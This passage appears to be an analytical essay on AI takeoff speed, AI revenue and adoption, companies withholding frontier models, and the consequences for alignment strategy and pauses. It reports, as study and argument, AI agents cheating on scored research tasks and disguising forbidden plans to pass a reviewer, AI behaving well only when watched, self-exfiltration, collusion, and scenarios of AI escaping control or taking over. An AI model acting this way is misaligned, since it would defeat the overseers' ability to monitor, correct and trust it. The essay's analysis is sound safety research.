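Davidson defines society-wide transformation as a roughly tenfold rise in growth, to about 30 percent a year. Automating half of all work over three years comes close to that rate, while automating 90 percent over twenty years falls well short, though the AI is equally capable in both cases. The calculation also errs on the high side, since it assumes that laid-off workers can immediately switch occupations, for example from accounting to nursing.

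Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reached a far lower estimate. It assumed AI would affect about 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years and cut their costs by about 14.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade. Both inputs came from studies of much weaker AI. If AI affected 40 percent of tasks and cut their costs by 50 percent, the same calculation would give a gain of 20 percent over the decade, or 1.8 percent a year.

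GATE is good evidence that scarce chips and unautomated tasks would not by themselves prevent very fast growth, but it is poor evidence for the fourth premise because it assumes little lag between capability and disruption. Acemoglu's estimate has the opposite weakness, since slow adoption is one of his assumptions.

### Revenue, use and output so far

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

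Some forecasts were too high. Todd's median forecast for the end of the year was $225 billion, which he thinks may be too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue is $20 billion below earlier projections.

AI's effect on the wider economy is still hard to detect. Todd sees no large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected, and world output is growing at about its usual 3 percent. Much of the reason is scale. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so $100 billion is less than a tenth of one percent of it. Todd also reports that AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with the 4 percent that most forecasters expected. If AI cut the time those tasks took by a third, it saved about 1.9 percent of working time. That is about 0.6 percent a year over the three years since ChatGPT appeared,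 a gain that normal economic fluctuations could easily hide.

AI revenue could stop being negligible quite soon. Li and Bye calculate that if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, or nearly 1 percent of world output. Fivefold growth is above the roughly 3.2-fold rate that separates slow from fast takeoff in the two-part economy described earlier. If that growth continued for several more years, which would be extraordinary, the takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's output test.

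The companies seem to be building for even more. Li and Bye estimate that if only a fifth of the planned computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. They warn that demand may not grow fast enough, which could leave a glut of agents. Current prices are also unlikely to last. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, and that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. When prices fall, usage grows faster than revenue, so if prices halve while revenue grows fivefold, customers are buying ten times as much.

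Harm has not spread as fast as use. Epoch AI's polls in June and September detected no increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Three months is a short time, and polls of individuals would miss an attack that a company kept quiet. But hacking should have one of the shortest lags, so the result is some evidence that even criminals take a while to exploit new abilities, or that defences are keeping up.

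### Models that stay inside companies

A company can also create a lag by keeping a model to itself. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Staff are reportedly debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones.

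The sources are anonymous, but public events support part of their account. Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude for the Riemann proof, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce the hundreds of mathematical results that the company published in October. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

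If a company withholds a model for R months, and the model's effects on customers appear L months after release, those effects appear R + L months after the model is built. Suppose superintelligence arrives 18 months after the model is built, and L is nine. If the company releases the model immediately, the effects appear in month nine, halfway to superintelligence. If it waits a year, they appear in month 21, three months after superintelligence.

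The company can meanwhile use the model to build the next one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic was using heavily in August for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions, and it was a smaller advance than Mythos. But if the company kept several generations in a row internal, its researchers would see steady progress while everyone else saw little change and then superintelligence. Christiano could be right that weaker systems come first even if the public never uses them.

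Commercial pressure makes such long delays less likely. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 1 September, the company was promising a broad release soon, with the strongest cyber abilities limited to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public and had to convince investors that they were growing.

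Competitors also limit how long a company can usefully withhold an ability. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones in cyber abilities by six to seven months. They presumably trail the best unreleased models by longer, but if a company held back an ability for two years, someone else would probably release it in that time.

Some effects do not depend on a model's release. The mathematical proofs changed young researchers' plans even though the researchers could not use the models that produced the proofs, and Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to unreleased AI. Withholding models mainly delays changes that require many users, such as the automation of office work. Stopping training, as some of the employees want, would instead lengthen the interval and give already released models more time to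 spread.

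## What the different views imply for alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, even when the systems are more capable than those people. Researchers who expect weaker AI to disrupt society first can hope for warnings, practice and help from the weaker systems. Those who expect superintelligence to arrive in a world much like today's have to prepare for it without first seeing a milder form.

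### Whether a disrupted interval is safer

If an AI lies to its operators or copies itself out of a test while it is still too weak to do lasting damage, its developers have an example to study and governments have a reason to act. Developers who improve AI in small steps can also compare each version with the last, which gives them a better chance of noticing problems. Once a company has AI about as capable as its own staff, it can use thousands of copies to find security flaws, monitor other AI systems and run alignment experiments.

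People may not heed the warnings, though. If society copes with small AI disasters for three years, many will conclude that it can cope with the next one. By then, hospitals and armies may depend on the technology, which could make it hard to restrict. Governments banned the pesticide DDT after it devastated bald eagles and other birds, but farmers had alternatives. No major nuclear power has cut its arsenal so far that it could no longer deter an attack.

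The most encouraging precedent is probably the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to limit some recombinant DNA experiments until they understood the dangers better. Their field was small, and hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet. The AI industry, by contrast, would be enormous, profitable and of great interest to militaries during a period of disruption before superintelligence.

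Early disruption also creates dangers. A government that sees its rival's AI improving may skip safety tests to keep up, or attack while it still can. Institutions may also have too much to do already. For example, the engineers who should be protecting a company's best model from theft might be busy replacing the company's cryptography.

A slower takeoff would probably leave several rival systems rather than one. If a single project got far ahead and its AI was aligned, that AI would only have to be strong enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. With many projects, an aligned AI might have to compete against systems whose makers had done nothing about safety. On the other hand, no single system could act unopposed, and people could use one system to check another, as long as the systems did not collude.

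On balance, an interval before superintelligence seems to make a good outcome more likely, but only if it is long enough for people to respond. Suppose a serious warning comes halfway through, and governments need 18 months to pass and enforce a law. They would finish six months before the end of a four-year interval, but a year after the end of a one-year interval. Haste and conflict can arise without such preparation, so a short interval could bring most of the dangers of early disruption and few of the benefits.

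### A decisive lead in a gradual takeoff

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one project, or one AI, could become able to take over the world even in a gradual takeoff. Many people expect a gradual takeoff to keep power divided, because every project would have competitors only slightly behind it. Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project or AI would gain this ability.

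He argued from military history that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had roughly a 90 percent chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

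Leads of that length are common. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo saw no reason for leaks to become 10 or 100 times as frequent just because research had sped up. AI companies can also operate on investors' money for years without selling their discoveries. The leading project would have everyone's public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so it could pull further ahead without doing more research than the rest of the world combined.

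Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. As an illustration, suppose a company has 300 ideas its rival lacks and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the rival is three years behind. If progress then becomes ten times as fast for both, mostly because of discoveries that everyone shares, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and can make up the 300 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need 3,000 secret ideas.

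Kokotajlo compared a lead during takeoff to the gap between two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If a strong wind behind both cars provides most of the acceleration, the gap in seconds shrinks. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century.

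This effect is weaker if the leader makes most of its progress alone. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. AI companies now keep their best methods secret, and automated research would let a leader rely more on its own discoveries, so his original worry has become somewhat more plausible again. A company might also gain control of a government without a war, through lobbying and activism that AI had made far more effective. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

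Kokotajlo was less worried about a human conqueror than about an unaligned AI inside the leading project. If he is right that a decisive lead remains possible, alignment researchers can't count on rival systems to contain an AI that goes wrong. A project that had aligned its AI could use such a lead to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

### Who will do the work

The interval also affects how many people will work on alignment. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect*, Buck Shlegeris (2022) argues that this changes what today's researchers should see as their job.

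In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did when he wrote. Few people who are not already worried will join the effort, so the worried ones must do most of the research themselves. They are like any scientific field with a hard technical problem to solve.

If weaker AI matters first, many alignment problems will appear in products that nobody thinks could end the world. Companies will put far more people to work on those problems than researchers worried about catastrophe could. Shlegeris describes today's alignment research as "a weird collaboration across time" with engineers who will be in charge later and may not be cautious enough. Researchers today should try to predict what those engineers will overlook. Choosing a good project then depends as much on guessing what will be obvious to whom, and when, as on technical judgement.

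Shlegeris applied this to some well-known proposals. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which Christiano devised, people use copies of the current AI to help train a better one. Shlegeris had thought only alignment researchers would come up with these methods. He came to think that companies would use simple versions anyway, since anyone with a system that answers questions will ask it to help check the next system. He summed this up as "IDA is futurism, not a proposal", which he called slightly exaggerated. On this view, the value of the research lay in working out where such methods stop working.

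Much of this has held up. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists ten failures with published tests, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and prompt injection, in which an AI obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading. Companies have good commercial reasons to fix most of these, since a bank, for example, won't buy an assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

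Companies have less reason to look for failures that don't yet hurt their business. For now, an AI that behaves well because it detects that it is being monitored is as good a product as one that would behave well anyway. Companies may also train away a visible symptom without fixing its cause.

Shlegeris's two cases leave out a possibility that has become more important since 2022. If companies keep their best models internal, their staff may see plenty of warnings while the public sees almost none. Outside researchers would then be working as if in a fast takeoff, even though the takeoff looked slow from inside the companies. Publishing what the internal models do wrong would be unusually valuable, because it would help the larger workforce that Shlegeris expects to form sooner.

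### Research suited to each view

Most alignment work fits one view of takeoff better than others, and people who disagree about a research project often disagree about takeoff without realising it.

| Work | When it is most useful | What could make it useless |
|---|---|---|
| Theory meant to hold for superintelligence | Superintelligence arrives with little warning, so methods must work without a rehearsal | Developers build AI that the theory does not describe, or the theory takes decades |
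| Experiments on current models | Each generation resembles the next, and problems appear while AI is weak | The worst behaviour first appears in systems too strong to stop |
| AI systems that do alignment research | AI is good at research for some time before it could overpower its developers | It speeds up other AI research much more, or it sabotages the work |
| Preparing governments and other institutions | Early disruption makes leaders willing to act | Events outrun them, or the world changes so much that the plans no longer fit |

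If AI transforms society well before it is superintelligent, researchers who focus on theory may spend a long time working out what a quick experiment could have shown. Relying on experiments is risky if takeoff is fast, because researchers can build up a long record of success on systems that were never dangerous.

Institutional work is harder to match to one view of takeoff. A detailed law written in 2026 might be irrelevant after two years of upheaval. Training officials to understand AI, or drafting emergency powers that suit several kinds of crisis, is more likely to stay useful. In a very fast takeoff, only arrangements already in force would help.

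### The first dangerous system

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, think people expect too much from practice with weaker AI. They argue that developers can learn safely only from AI that is too weak to kill them, but must apply the lessons to AI that is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky compares this to raising a dragon in a city. However well the baby dragon behaves, its keepers must be right about the adult the first time it is strong enough to burn the city down. This remains true if they take ten years to raise it, or raise a hundred dragons.

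He expects many things to change between the two stages. An AI might become smarter than any of its overseers, design its own successors and gain options it never had in training. In his hypothetical example, there are two dozen such changes. Developers notice early signs of twelve and deliberately recreate six others, which leaves six that nobody prepared for.

AI poses an extra problem for testing because it may know whether it is being tested. An AI that wants power has a reason to behave differently once it has a real chance of getting it, so earlier tests may not show how it will act then. Car crash tests avoid this problem because the test car is nearly identical to the cars sold. Developers can stage fake opportunities to gain power, but a highly capable AI might recognise them.

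Shlegeris accepts that nobody can remove all the risk from this step, but he objects that Yudkowsky treats two thresholds as one. AI might begin to plot against people at one level of ability and become able to defeat them at another. If plotting starts long before AI can succeed at it, developers can catch it and test remedies. If it starts only long after AI has surpassed people, developers will have very capable AI that is not plotting and can help with alignment. The worst case is that the two thresholds are close together.

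His reply is persuasive for a slow takeoff but much weaker for a fast one. If AI improves quickly enough, it may cross thresholds that are far apart in ability within weeks of each other. It also matters whether safety measures can back one another up. Suppose six problems appear only in dangerous systems, and each fix has a two-thirds chance of still working. If every fix has to work, the chance of success is about 9 percent. If developers have two independent fixes for each problem and either is enough, the chance rises to about 49 percent. But a hostile AI would look for ways to defeat both fixes at once, so they may be less independent than they appear in tests.

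### Dividing effort under uncertainty

Nobody knows whether there will be a usable interval, so researchers have to choose under uncertainty. Suppose that plan A is a programme of experiments on weaker AI. It succeeds half the time if there is an interval and never otherwise. Plan B is a theory that succeeds 5 percent of the time regardless. If p is the chance of an interval, plan A succeeds with probability 0.5p. It is better than plan B if:

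0.5p > 0.05, or p > 10 percent

Someone who thinks an interval is unlikely could therefore still sensibly work on plan A, because at p = 20 percent plan A is twice as likely to succeed as plan B.

MIRI's argument is a reason to doubt that experiments on weaker AI would work 50 percent of the time, even with an interval. If they would work only a tenth of the time, p has to exceed 50 percent before plan A is better. People who favour plan B may agree with everyone else about takeoff speed but expect less from these experiments.

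Shlegeris's argument changes the calculation in another way, because companies might carry out plan A without any help. Let q be the chance that they do so if there is an interval. A researcher who chooses plan B then gets the benefit of the companies' work too, and plan B matters only if that work fails. Choosing plan A is better if:

0.5p > 0.5pq + 0.05(1 − 0.5pq)

This simplifies to p > 0.1 / (1 − 0.95q).

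| Chance that companies do plan A anyway | Chance of an interval needed to favour plan A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 80% | 42% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 95% or more | Plan B is always better |

When companies are nearly certain to run the experiments, one more person running them adds almost nothing, even if the experiments are humanity's best hope.

Experiments can still be a better choice than theory if they study something companies will miss. Suppose companies will certainly do plan A but will neglect a problem such as AI that behaves well only when watched. If a researcher's work on that problem raises plan A's chance of success from 50 to 60 percent, it adds 0.1p. Plan B adds 0.05(1 − 0.5p), so the neglected experiment is better whenever p is above 40 percent. Shlegeris's advice amounts to looking for such neglected work.

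The inputs to this calculation are guesses, and people may overestimate p because the prospect of no interval is so bleak. An inflated p makes the plan that relies on an interval look better than it is. A field of several hundred researchers can guard against this error better than one person can, by funding both plans until one more researcher would add about as much to either.

### AI systems that do alignment research

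Companies hope to use the interval to hand much of alignment research to AI. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested how much of this work AI could do. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix in small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any result. It then had about half an hour on one chip to train the model.

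To score a method, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect result it covered:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Each method's score was the geometric mean of its results on three to five tests, so it fell to zero if any test showed no improvement. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 percent. The agents never saw the test questions. A method also failed outright if it significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

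The agents found methods that improved results on all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test they had not been working towards, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. The agents' search overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic.

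Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is inflated because it was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were lucky. But AI can make that many attempts, which people usually can't. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

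During a takeoff, developers would need AI to align a successor more capable than itself. Researchers tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 and an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8, which had received only part of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. However, the score covers only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

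In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's imperfect answers, much as a superhuman AI might have to learn from people. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and closed 97 percent of the performance gap between training on the weaker model's answers and training on correct ones.

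Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Mostly the agents resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, though a few disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the winning methods came from cheating. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a system that was might tamper with the scoring or submit subtly bad research.

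A computer could score all these tasks. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automated alignment is more dangerous where people have to judge the results, because people will miss some of the AI's errors. Chen and colleagues also note that the agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear only when an AI works by itself for days. Developers may need many such runs to see one failure. Alignment could then improve more slowly than other abilities, which give quicker feedback.

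The effect on the interval could be large. Suppose that, at the old pace, superintelligence is four years away and alignment needs three more years of work, so alignment would be ready a year early. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, superintelligence arrives after one year and alignment is ready after nine months, three months early. If AI makes capabilities research four times as fast but alignment research only twice as fast, alignment takes 18 months and is six months late.

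### Choosing what to research

Someone also has to decide which failures to fix. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls work whose results anyone can measure "number-go-up tasks." Even if AI took over all of this work, people would still have to choose which numbers matter. Some questions are hard to quantify, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. The essay still urges researchers to build more safety benchmarks, because companies are already using benchmarks to speed up AI research in general.

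In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI can make such choices. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score them again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and scored one proposal clearly higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for random guessing.

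With so few pairs, the margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so even 60 percent might be luck. Almost all the other models also scored too close to chance to distinguish from guessing. The human figure of 83 percent agreement is uncertain too, because it comes from only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals. Agreement is also weak evidence of being right. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, and they could all be wrong about which research will matter for systems that don't exist yet.

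AI does much better at choosing experiments once it has a clear goal. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, with a separate agent writing the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power for its experiments as the best human expert on each problem. By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have not accelerated in the same way, so AI has mainly become quicker at reaching a given result.

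The two tests can't be compared directly, because in *TasteVal* a model sees the outcome of each experiment and can change course, while in *TASTE* it has to judge a proposal from the text alone. Still, AI research in general offers many more problems with that kind of feedback than alignment does. If this pattern persists, AI will speed up the general AI research that shortens the interval more than the alignment research that makes use of it. People who are good at deciding what to study would become more valuable as AI improves, because they would be the bottleneck.

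### Pausing or pacing development

Another option is to lengthen the interval deliberately. A pause would temporarily stop companies from training more capable models. Pacing would let them continue but limit how quickly one generation could follow another.

After METR's November report, Lifland and colleagues called for extremely urgent action, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They don't think companies are on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and a misaligned one could design its own successors. Kokotajlo and many co-authors had already outlined a longer delay in a policy roadmap called *AI 2040*. Under that plan, which Kokotajlo discussed with Lawfare, the United States and China would make their AI research so transparent to each other that neither had to race.

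The obvious objection is that someone won't stop, and a company that pauses alone will eventually lose its lead. If the best Chinese models are about 90 days behind, as some experts estimate, American companies could pause by themselves for roughly three months before losing first place. Lifland and colleagues answer that racing may not preserve a lead either, because China could probably steal the method for training an SAR, and perhaps the model itself. This is a good reason to doubt the benefits of racing, but it doesn't explain how to get China to pause. Transparency might make that possible if inspectors could detect secret training, but detection gets harder as AI research depends less on enormous, visible training runs and more on better software.

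A badly designed pause could also make the later takeoff more abrupt. If companies stopped training for two years while the computing power available for one run kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the first run after the pause could be about six times as large as the last one before it. Developers would skip intermediate models they might have learned from. Pacing, which lets companies scale up in small steps, avoids much of this problem. Companies might also resist it less because they could earn money from each generation, but they could argue at each stage that the next small step was harmless.

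Delaying superintelligence carries its own risk if weaker AI is already dangerous. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone uses weaker AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with an engineered virus, five extra years add almost 5 percentage points of risk. The delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger from superintelligence by more than that. Patients who would have benefited from AI-designed medicines would also have to wait. People who expect AI to be adopted over decades, like ordinary technologies, see little reason to accept these drawbacks because they think society will have time to adapt anyway.

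Supporters of a pause disagree about how much it would achieve. Some people on MIRI's side think ten years might be too short to solve alignment, while Shlegeris thinks ten years with human-level AI to help would make a great difference. He thinks the best time to stop is when AI can do a lot of alignment research but can't yet escape control. On MIRI's view, waiting for that moment is reckless because nobody knows how to recognise it. A pause that starts too early mostly gives more time to human researchers, who are slow, and one that starts too late achieves nothing. If the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 are right, too early and too late may be only months apart, and governments would have to agree on the terms before they knew whether the timing was right.
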